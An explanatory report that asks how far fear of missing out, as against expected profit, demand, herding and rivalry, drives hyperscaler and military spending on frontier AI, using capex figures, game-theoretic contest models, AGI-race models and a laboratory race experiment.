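# What drives investor and military enthusiasm for frontier AI, and how much of it is fear of missing out

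## Who is paying for frontier AI, and what would count as fear of missing out

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the computing capacity needed to build and run them. A handful of developers make the models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The capacity sits in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips with their own networks, cooling and power supply. Both are expensive, and a few large technology companies have sharply raised their spending on them since 2024. The US armed forces have asked for tens of billions of dollars to build their own computing capacity.

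Executives usually explain the spending by saying that customers are waiting. Critics suspect fear of missing out, which means acting mainly because others are acting and because falling behind seems worse than a bad investment. People often use the phrase as an insult, but it can also describe a motive that a sensible person might have, and there can be evidence for or against someone having it.

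### Who spends, who lends and who owns

Most of the money passes through five hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up their capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The figures are in billions of dollars and come mainly from company filings and earnings statements.

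| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

The total hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. The 2026 forecast implies fivefold growth in the three years after that, to about 2.4% of US gross domestic product, well above the roughly 1.5% that telecommunications investment reached in the late 1990s. The ratio is rough because the companies spend worldwide. The totals also include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing.

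Planned spending has risen since Wachter and Wachter wrote in June. By late October, the four companies other than Oracle were planning to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), compared with $690 billion in the table. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year (International Business Times, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, 2026). In their latest quarter, the five companies spent $230.4 billion, more than double the figure a year before (PYMNTS Intelligence, *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 2026). That was $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and every company except Microsoft had to draw on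 reserves or raise money.

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of this capacity. *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), from the German stock-market site Aktiencheck, compares OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year, a Wall Street Journal figure, with reported commitments to take about $750 billion of computing. Some suppliers also own part of their customers. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, which has promised to buy a further $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic, according to Aktiencheck's *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock* (2026). When a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products, this is called circular financing. It makes the customer's orders weaker evidence of demand, because part of the money came from the supplier.

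Young AI companies also raise money from venture funds, which expect a few large successes to pay for many failures. Passing over the one company that succeeds can cost such a fund more than backing several that fail, so some fear of missing out is a normal part of its calculations. Sovereign funds invest a state's money and may have strategic aims besides a return. In a small American example, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) asked for $1 billion in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) to start a fund that would invest in AI hardware, among other things, both for returns and for national security.

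Unlike the others, lenders receive interest at best and lose their principal at worst, so they earn nothing extra if a borrower does very well. They have still become important. The five hyperscalers issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). But lenders' confidence has limits. In late November, the yield on some bonds of CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing, rose to almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

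The nearest comparable figure for the American armed forces is the $58.5 billion that the government requested for AI and joint command-and-control systems in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). That is about 8% of the five companies' 2026 total in the table and 4% of the department's whole request. The comparison somewhat overstates military spending. Of the $58.5 billion, $46 billion would pay for computing infrastructure over several years and is part of a larger package that Congress had not approved by mid-October, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026).

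### Why managers and shareholders may disagree

Managers decide whether to build a data centre, but their interests only partly overlap with those of the shareholders who own the result. A manager's pay, standing and job depend on one company, whereas a large pension fund often holds shares in all five hyperscalers and their suppliers. If Microsoft spends $50 billion to take customers from Amazon, and Amazon spends $50 billion to keep them, each management may have served its own company well, but the fund has paid for both efforts and nothing has changed. It recovers part of the loss if it also owns shares in the firms that sold the equipment. A Barron's analysis in Mint (2026) found in August that five suppliers with high exposure to AI capital spending had returned 100% on average since the start of 2026, while the five hyperscalers had lost 3.6%.

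Managers also face more blame for wrongly holding back alone than for overbuilding alongside every rival, because a manager who overbuilds can point out that the rivals did the same. But managers see orders and unreleased models that outsiders do not, so a disagreement with shareholders does not prove the managers wrong.

"Investor enthusiasm" covers both companies' readiness to build and shareholders' readiness to approve, and by late 2026 the two had clearly diverged. In Bank of America's November survey of 169 investors, a record 38% thought that companies were investing too much, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (2026). Only 16% wanted companies to raise capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Alphabet's shares had fallen 7% in July, the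 day after it raised its spending plan. In October they fell 12.3% in a day, although the company had just reported that its cloud revenue had doubled, according to Aktiencheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Even so, the investors surveyed in November still held, on balance, more technology shares than their benchmarks.

### The candidate motives

The simplest motive is **expected profit**. A company builds because it thinks future returns will exceed the cost of capital. This hope is greatest in a winner-take-most market, where a few leading firms are expected to keep most of the profit. A narrower motive is **present demand**, where customers already want more capacity than the company has. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gave this reason in July, when he told investors that even $220 billion of spending would leave Amazon short of capacity in 2026 (Hindustan Times,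 2026).

Several other motives depend on what competitors do. **Defence of market share** is spending that protects an existing position but earns no new profit, as when a search company builds a chatbot to keep its users from leaving for a competitor's. **Pre-emption** is moving early to gain an advantage that later movers cannot win back. **Herding** is copying others, either because they seem to know more or because people are blamed less for a mistake that others also made. The second reason for herding overlaps with **managers' career incentives**, the lopsided penalties described above.

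**Belief in transformative AI** is the expectation that AI will change the economy, or human life, at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who hold it may accept risks that look reckless to everyone else. Armed forces may buy AI for its **military usefulness**, because it finds targets, plans supplies or handles paperwork better than existing methods. They may also buy it from **fear of a rival state**, whether or not they have a use for it yet. The rival may see those purchases as a threat and buy AI too, which leaves both states less secure. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

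A single budget line can combine these motives. The Department of War linked its planned computing infrastructure to the aim of winning "the AI arms race". It also argued that buying scattered clusters of chips, as it does now, is inefficient, which would be a reason to build the infrastructure even if no other country had an AI programme.

Fear of a rival can be rational. Suppose a company earns $100 billion from an established product. An AI version would cost $60 billion and bring in $20 billion of new revenue, a loss of $40 billion. If neither the company nor its rival builds one, the company keeps its $100 billion. If only the rival builds one, customers leave and the company's earnings fall to $30 billion. If both build one, the company keeps its $100 billion but loses $40 billion on the AI version, leaving $60 billion. So if the rival builds, the company does better by building too,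 even though the project loses money on its own.

Fear of missing out is therefore a feature that some of the nine motives can share, rather than a tenth motive. Defence, pre-emption, herding, career incentives and fear of a rival state all count as fear of missing out when investors or militaries act mainly because of what others do and see falling behind as worse than a loss.

### Three tests

Evidence offered to show that fear of missing out drives AI spending often measures something else. Hindustan Times reported a concern that technology executives were overinvesting for this reason, citing a July survey in which 45% of fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets. That survey measures how much investors worry about losses, not why executives spend. Wachter and Wachter instead infer companies' beliefs from their spending, a method called revealed preference. But their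 model assumes that firms maximise their value, so it cannot distinguish a firm that expects high returns from one that is afraid to stop.

Three questions help tell the motives apart, because each motive, acting alone, would lead to a different set of answers. Does spending rise when a rival spends more, even if the spender's own demand hasn't changed? Does it continue when the expected return is poor? Would it fall if rivals credibly stopped spending?

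| Motive | A rival spends more | The expected return is poor | Rivals credibly stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | Little change, or a fall as the market fills | Spending stops | Spending rises, as rivals' customers come free |
| Present demand | No change | Spending stops unless customers pay more | Spending rises |
| Defence of market share | Spending rises | Spending continues | Spending falls |
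| Pre-emption | Spending rises or comes sooner | Spending stops if the prize looks small | Spending slows |
| Herding and career incentives | Spending rises | Spending continues while others continue | Spending falls |
| Belief in transformative AI | No change | Believers do not accept that it is poor | No change |
| Military usefulness | No change | Spending stops if the systems fail in use | No change |
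| Fear of a rival state | Spending rises | Spending continues | Spending falls |

Hyperscalers raising their budgets together does not by itself show fear of missing out, because a surge in customer demand would have the same effect. Budgets can also rise when several companies bid for the same chips and memory, since each pays more for the same quantity. Meta attributed one increase in its 2026 capital spending forecast partly to higher component prices, International Business Times reported. Convincing evidence would be a company ordering more equipment after a rival's announcement while its own customer orders and usage stayed flat. Meta is a natural place to look because it has no public cloud business comparable to those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so demand for rented capacity cannot explain most of what it builds.

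**Poor returns.** By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of the four largest spenders, which is the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. That alone does not show a poor return. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years and its data centres between seven and forty, so it pays for them long before it earns most of the revenue. The test depends on the return managers expected when they decided to spend, and on the alternative they compared it with. In the invented example, the return is very poor compared with leaving the money in the bank but good compared with losing the customers. Spending that managers can justify only by the second comparison is defensive and meets the test.

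**A credible stop.** This question best separates profit from fear as a motive, but it is the hardest to test. If a rival credibly stopped building, a company building for profit should build more, and one building out of fear should ease off. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and other industry leaders agreed. AI and chip shares fell worldwide, and chip shares recovered within about a week, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). A month later Amazon and Alphabet told investors to expect still higher capex in 2027. But nobody had stopped, and public agreement gives competitors little assurance that anyone will. Even a real halt would take time to show up in the accounts, because companies have already committed to future purchases. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of these commitments at the end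 of September. More than half of the fund managers in the November survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months. If one does so for its own reasons, such as a shortage of cash, while customers keep ordering, the response of the other four will be the closest test yet of their motives.

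## What economic theory says about competing to invest

Whether a company should keep building after a rival stops depends on what it would earn by continuing and by stopping. Economists compare these outcomes in a payoff table, like the invented example below, in which two firms each decide whether to build a large group of data centres. The figures are profits in billions of dollars, with Firm A's first.

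| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | −2, 14 |
| **A builds** | 14, −2 | 4, 4 |

If B holds back, A earns 14 by building and 10 by holding back. If B builds, A earns 4 by building and loses 2 by holding back. A is therefore better off building whether or not B builds, and B faces the same choice. Both build and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 10 if neither had built. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

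A has two separate reasons to build. If B doesn't build, A earns an extra 4 by building, and wanting that gain is ordinary ambition. If B builds, A turns a loss of 2 into a profit of 4 by building too, and this second reason, worth 6, is the one that should be called fear of missing out. An outsider who sees only A's order for chips cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

Goswami (2026) argues in *The AI Investment Cycle* that the largest technology firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because falling behind threatens their existence while overinvesting only costs them money. This conclusion depends on the payoffs assumed for each choice, and different payoffs could produce a different game.

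### When a rival's building should change a firm's mind

The next table shows only Firm A's profit, in four versions of the choice.

| Game | If B holds back | If B builds |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back 10, build 14 | Hold back −2, build 4 |
| Chicken | Hold back 10, build 14 | Hold back −2, build −6 |
| Assurance game | Hold back 10, build 9 | Hold back −2, build 4 |
| Return does not depend on B | Hold back 10, build 14 | Hold back 10, build 14 |

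In **chicken**, named after two drivers who speed towards each other, the worst result comes when neither gives way. If B is certain to build, A should yield and lose 2 rather than build and lose 6. Each firm therefore wants to convince the other that it won't back out, and announcing a huge budget or signing a ten-year power contract may help. If the hyperscalers were playing chicken, a firm commitment by one company should make another cut its plans. Their budgets have so far risen together, which counts against chicken, although both sides can also end up building in that game if each expects the other to yield.

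The same market can be a prisoner's dilemma for one firm and a game of chicken for another. Goswami points out that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for AI out of profitable older businesses, while the model developers depend on outside money. Alphabet could write off many data centres and survive on its advertising income. A heavily indebted company might go bankrupt if everyone overbuilt, so overinvesting, like underinvesting, could threaten its survival.

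In the **assurance game**, building alone is slightly worse than mutual restraint, so A builds only if it expects B to build. This is the purest case of fear of missing out, and the only one of the four games in which A would stop because B had credibly stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would still build, because it would get 14 by building alone and 10 if neither firm built. A company that began building out of fear may therefore continue out of ambition after its rival gives up, and the firms would get 10 each only under an agreement that binds them both.

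A firm whose return does not depend on rivals needs to consider only whether the project is profitable. Under the simplified condition for hyperscalers in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), yearly AI revenue must cover one year's share of the capital expenditure, the running costs and the cost of capital. If data centres cost $100 billion to build, last five years, cost $10 billion a year to run and have a 10% cost of capital, they need about $40 billion of revenue a year. If they would bring in only $25 billion, a firm with no rivals should not build them, although a firm defending an older business still might.

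Firms that face each other every year might still escape the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms each hold back until one of them builds, and both build every year after that. The firm that builds first gains 4 once and loses 6 in every later year. With these numbers, restraint pays for any firm that values next year's dollar at 40 cents or more today, which nearly every firm does. Restraint fails if firms cannot see each other's plans in time, or if competition law forbids them to coordinate. It also fails if they believe one round of building will decide the market permanently, because the loser could never retaliate.

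### How much firms spend in a contest

A payoff table has only two choices, but companies also decide how much to spend. In a contest, every participant pays its costs, win or lose, and more spending raises the chance or share of winning. The standard version bears the name of the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose that *n* firms compete for a prize worth *V*, and that each firm's share of the prize equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *Y* makes a profit of

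xV/(x + Y) − x.

It should go on spending until an extra dollar brings back exactly one dollar of prize. An extra dollar brings back YV/(x + Y)², so the firm stops where

YV/(x + Y)² = 1.

Equal firms all spend the same amount, *x*, so *Y* = (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Substituting these gives spending of (n − 1)V/n² per firm and (n − 1)V/n in total. For a prize of $1 trillion, the results in billions of dollars are as follows.

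| Number of firms | Each spends | All spend | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 750 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 40 |

Five firms together spend four-fifths of the prize competing for it. If they could all agree to spend $1 billion each, they would divide the prize in the same way and each keep $199 billion. Yet every firm in this contest acts rationally and makes a profit. Overinvestment by an industry is therefore poor evidence of fear, because firms that only want the prize also overinvest.

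The formula also complicates the tests of motive. If one of five firms drops out, the other four each raise their spending from $160 billion to $187.5 billion, because the prize is easier to win. A firm that gave no thought to rivalry would do the same, so one hyperscaler's withdrawal would be a weaker test than a general halt. If all its rivals stopped, a contestant could win the prize by spending almost nothing.

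The standard contest doesn't produce an upward spiral either. If one of the five firms spends another $10 billion and the rest stay put, any other firm does best by cutting its own budget by about $4 billion, since each dollar now buys a smaller share. Matching a rival's increase makes sense if the increase is also evidence that the prize is larger. It can also make sense if a small lead wins far more than a proportional share, or if the firm fears dropping out of contention.

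All this assumes that the spending adds nothing to the prize. That assumption fits a lobbying battle over a single licence better than it fits AI, where more computing capacity produces better models and serves more customers. Suppose the prize, in billions of dollars, is 20 times the square root of the firms' total spending. Firms that acted as one would spend $100 billion to win $200 billion. Two competing firms would spend $225 billion to share $300 billion, and five would spend $324 billion to share $360 billion. Competition still leads to overbuilding, and the industry's surplus shrinks from $100 billion to $75 billion and then to $36 billion, but the spending also enlarges the prize. Customers may gain as well, if they pay less for AI than it is worth to them, so data centres that are a bad deal for shareholders can still benefit the public.

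### The BIS estimate of over-investment

The most direct application of contest theory to the present boom is *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The paper models firms that compete for a few dominant positions.

The model treats AI investment as a contest in which the whole sector drives progress but only a handful of winners collect the rewards, as The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust* explains. Some of the revenue a firm hopes to gain from another data centre would otherwise have gone to a rival. The firm counts this revenue as a gain, but the rival loses it, so society gets nothing from the transfer. Firms therefore invest more than the technology's return to society would justify.

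Timing makes the problem worse because firms rush to commit money early in the hope of a head start. After that, only a strong improvement in AI's productivity can sustain the boom, and the more capacity firms have built, the stronger that improvement must be. Larger booms are therefore more likely to disappoint, and the disappointment does more damage.

If AI investments disappoint, the damage will depend on how much debt financed them. AI hardware is specialised, so the natural buyers of an unwanted cluster of chips are other AI companies, which will be short of money at the same time. Borrowers who must sell will therefore get very low prices, and the more they owe, the more they will lose.

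Circular financing spreads losses. If an AI developer fails, a hyperscaler that owns part of it loses both an investment and a customer. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that one firm's failure can spread to others, especially when a few firms are at the centre of the network.

Rungcharoenkitkul calibrates the model using company accounts and disclosed deals. In the model, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level in a conservative baseline, and about three times where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra purchases. At 1.5 times, a third of investment is excess, which would be about $250 billion if it applied to the whole $755 billion that the five hyperscalers may spend in 2026. At three times, the excess would be about $500 billion. These figures are only a rough illustration, since not all of that money goes on AI.

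The gap between 1.5 and three shows how much depends on demand, which nobody can yet observe for the AI services of 2030. When demand is inelastic, extra capacity mostly pushes prices down. The industry's revenue hardly grows, so a firm that expands gains mainly by taking revenue from its rivals. Likewise, in the square-root example, doubling the investment raises revenue by 41%, and five firms spend 3.2 times the efficient amount. If doubling it raised revenue by only 23%, they would spend 4.5 times the efficient amount.

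The belief that only a few firms will win matters just as much. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) says this belief may partly explain the investment race. The report adds that in adverse scenarios the sector's total payoff could fall below what it invested. Shortages of power and chips could also add to over-investment, because firms sign long contracts to secure future supply.

The calibration cannot settle whether firms are really investing to win a contest. Accounts and deal announcements show what firms owe, own and have promised to buy, but not why, and a firm that was only serving its customers would have debts, assets and purchase commitments too. Rungcharoenkitkul's warning about the present boom likewise depends on firms' motives. It applies "to the extent that contest motives also shape investment decisions", as quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom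 to Bust*.

### Why a rival removes the reward for waiting

Uncertainty is normally a reason to wait, so early commitment is puzzling at first sight. Suppose a project costs $100 billion, and in a year the firm will learn whether it is worth $180 billion or $40 billion, with equal odds. Building now brings an expected profit of $10 billion. If the firm waits, it can build only in the good case, so it has a half chance of making $80 billion, for an expected profit of $40 billion. The right to decide later, which economists call a real option, is thus worth $30 billion more than building now. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. If the two possible values were $200 billion and $20 billion, the expected profit from building now would still be $10 billion, but the expected profit from waiting would be $50 billion.

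When a competitor might take the whole market during the year, waiting is worth $40 billion only if the competitor doesn't move. The firm should still wait unless it thinks the chance of the competitor moving is more than 75%. If the competitor's success would also destroy $20 billion of the firm's existing business, that threshold drops to 50%. Investing early to pre-empt a rival therefore makes sense only if the firm believes that the rival is likely to move soon and that its lead would last. A company whose customers could switch back a year later would lose much less by waiting.

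Enough uncertainty can make two competitors both delay investing, according to work by the economist Helen Weeds that Tan (2026) cites in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan argues that a shared danger, however large, does not restrain competitors in this way once a race is under way.

Tan's case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Two players each have the option to deploy it first, at a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system does what its makers intend and is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader the rest. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The payoffs are:

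- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a player compares the two roles. Leading is better than following when *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), which does not depend on *D*. But leading is better than a world in which nobody deploys only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

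In an invented example, the cost is 100, the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the chance of success is 80% and the follower's share is zero. The thresholds are 125 and 375. If the prize is worth 200, the leader expects to lose 140 and the follower 200, so each player wants to lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the upper threshold to 625 but leaves the lower one at 125, so the greater danger widens the region without deterring anyone.

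A player that believes it is safer than its rival has another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. In this example, if the player puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at only 70%, it values going first by 100 more than before. That offsets the whole cost, so the player would deploy however small the prize.

The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the rival will deploy if the player does not. Tan notes that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon starts earlier, when both sides can still choose whether to race, and that mutual restraint is stable in that model if the danger exceeds the advantage of moving first. In Tan's model, more time for safety work raises the chance of success, but Tan compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves the value of waiting to future research. The second assumption is that the follower gets close to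 nothing. In the example with a catastrophe of 1,000, giving the follower 40% of the market brings both thresholds to 625, and the suicide region disappears.

### Racing for a prize with a negative expected value

Formal models of AI races predate the present boom. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) modeled the race as an all-pay contest, in which losers do not recover their costs. Researchers have since modeled how far competition can push firms beyond what they themselves would want.

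*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety work lowers the risk of disaster. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for firms below a critical market size and a negative one above it, but they race even when it is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer the disaster even if it stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

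This is the cancellation Tan describes, and it produces an unusually strong form of fear of missing out, in which a firm would prefer that nobody had the technology but still spends money to be first. This could also explain why some executives call for regulation while raising their budgets. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that such calls may not be purely public-spirited, since a rule that bound everyone would relieve the pressure on each firm to keep pace.

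The argument applies only partly to ordinary investment. A disaster that would strike companies whether or not they invested gives them no reason to hold back, but financial risk should still restrain them, because only the owner of a wasted data centre pays for it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to isolate how much of the hurry to develop AI comes from competition rather than other causes. In its model, three labs choose how much of their computing to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

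Each lab in the model has three reasons to hurry:

- It prefers to have its money sooner.
- It bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
- Arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A lead of one year multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan then removes the contest by awarding the prize by lottery. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule. But the share of the improvement that comes from removing the contest depends on the order of the changes. If each lab must first count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects, because a lab that ignores most of the danger gives more weight to every private advantage. The next table also gives Gan's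 results for a lower level of danger.

| Contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

These percentages come from a model, not from data on real companies. Gan assumes how fast the labs race and then makes the contest strong enough to produce that speed, so the contest's large role follows partly from that assumption, as Gan acknowledges. The calculation does show that impatience and disregard for others' safety could not by themselves explain such a pace. Gan also leaves out the income that labs earn from customers during the race, so the model can't be used to compare the effect of the contest with that of present demand.

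The two models also differ on what would happen if one firm slowed down. UChicago News reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible commitment by one firm to go slower should lead competitors to slow down too, to everyone's benefit. In Gan's calculation, if one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% of their computing to 35%. That achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Rivals may even speed up when a lab slows only a little, if the prize is small compared with what every lab would keep anyway.

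### Herding

In a contest, a rival's investment changes what a firm can earn. Herding can arise without this effect, even among firms that do not compete for customers.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), Abhijit Banerjee showed how copying people who seem to know more can lead everyone to the wrong choice. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. General opinion slightly favours A. Each person also has a private tip, and all tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person with the one tip for A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person has a tip for B but infers that the first had a tip for A. The two tips cancel out, so the second person follows general opinion and also picks A. The second person would have picked A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision. Everyone reasons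 correctly, yet all hundred end up at A because most of the tips go unused.

If AI investment works like this, a long list of large budgets may contain little more information than the first budget. A company seeing weak demand from its own customers would discount that evidence because Microsoft or Amazon appears to know better. But the example assumes people choose once and see only what others chose. Hyperscalers revise their budgets every quarter, see their own orders and usage, and read each other's revenue figures, so if they have followed each other into a mistake, they should have more chances to correct it.

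*Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, models how managers herd to avoid blame. In the model, some managers are able and others are not, and nobody knows which, including the managers themselves. Able managers tend to receive the same information because they are all observing something true, while the others receive noise. When two managers make the same choice, observers therefore take it as a sign that both may be able. If the investment then fails, observers can attribute the failure to bad luck that misled able managers too. A manager who fails alone looks like one who received only noise. The second manager to decide may therefore copy the first and ignore private information that points the other way.

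This theory applies only if managers care about their reputations as well as their company's profits. It fits a hired chief executive, whom the board can dismiss, better than it fits Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of Meta's votes. It also requires that observers judge managers against each other, as investors do when they compare the hyperscalers' results every quarter.

Theories of herding and contests predict different responses to new information. If a company learned that its rivals had based their budgets on poor evidence, a manager who was herding would lose the reason to copy them, but one in a contest would still have to worry about the capacity they were building. Herding can also reduce investment. Once a respected company cuts its budget, managers who invested to avoid blame can cut theirs for the same reason, even if demand for their own products hasn't changed.

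### The beliefs that the models take as given

These theories show what firms would do if they held certain beliefs, but they can't show that real firms hold them. The spending in 2026 is compatible with a prisoner's dilemma, a contest for a few dominant positions, herding, or companies that each expect good returns whatever the others do. Wachter and Wachter, for instance, explain the spending as a response to a large expected jump in AI's productivity.

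In these models, the decision to invest depends most on how much of the market a firm believes a follower would keep, how soon it expects a rival to move, and how much existing profit it believes it would lose by holding back. Small differences in these beliefs can reverse the decision. In the waiting example, an executive who thinks there is a 70% chance that a rival will move should delay a $100 billion project, while one who thinks the chance is 80% should start at once.

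## What experiments show about people who are falling behind

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and tells every player what they are. This makes it easier to see whether people take bigger risks because a rival is pulling ahead. The experiment closest to the AI race found some signs that they do, but its evidence is weaker than its title implies.

### An AI race for small stakes

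Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and had them play in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's previous choice and current position. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Both players also earned a few points in each round, and unsafe development always earned 1.4 points more than safe development.

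A player who chose unsafe development in every round and won had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the version of the game, of a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. Choosing unsafe development in half the rounds halved that risk. Losers faced no setback. The next table shows the average earnings, in points, of players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
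|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

In the 10% version of the game, unsafe development was the better choice whatever the rival did. In the 60% and 90% versions, it was better only against an unsafe rival, as in the assurance game. But players could also mix safe and unsafe rounds. Against a rival who always played safe, a single unsafe round was enough to win by half a step, with a risk of only about 10% even in the most dangerous version. Players therefore had reason to choose unsafe development out of ambition as well as fear.

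Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels of risk. Two players who always chose it at 90% could expect 7 points each instead of 59, so either participants were strongly drawn to racing or many had not worked out the odds.

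In the 10% version, the unsafe share was 64%. The lower risk may not be the only reason this figure was higher, because the researchers added this version after running the other two, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

### What predicted unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This part of their work was exploratory, and researchers who examine many possible patterns will find some by chance.

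The most consistent predictor in the main analysis was the rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds of the player doing the same were about 1.8 times as high (a log-odds coefficient of about 0.6). A player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time would therefore choose it about 65% of the time. These figures apply to players who had chosen safe development in the previous round and were about level with their rival.

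The researchers' preregistered model, which allows each pair its own general tendency towards unsafe play, gives a smaller effect. The coefficient falls to 0.28, equivalent to an increase of about a third in the odds, and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). The player's own last move was a stronger predictor in this model. However, players who copy each other develop a shared tendency, so the model may also remove some of the effect it is meant to measure.

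The evidence about falling behind is even weaker. In the fullest version of the main analysis, the effect of a player's position depended on what both players had just done. The next table converts the coefficients into the change in a player's odds of making an unsafe choice when they are one step further behind.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| Both safe | +34% |
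| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both unsafe | −19% |

The first figure is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice of the game. There is better evidence (p = 0.011) for a difference between players who had just played safe, who tended to turn to unsafe development when they were behind, and players who had just taken a risk, who tended to ease off. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position across all situations, players who were behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose unsafe development. This average could hide some fear of falling behind, because people who prefer unsafe development get ahead and then keep choosing it.

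Even a clear effect could have a cause other than fear. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could choose unsafe development without risk and earn an extra 1.4 points a round. By contrast, an AI company that builds too much and loses still owes the money it borrowed.

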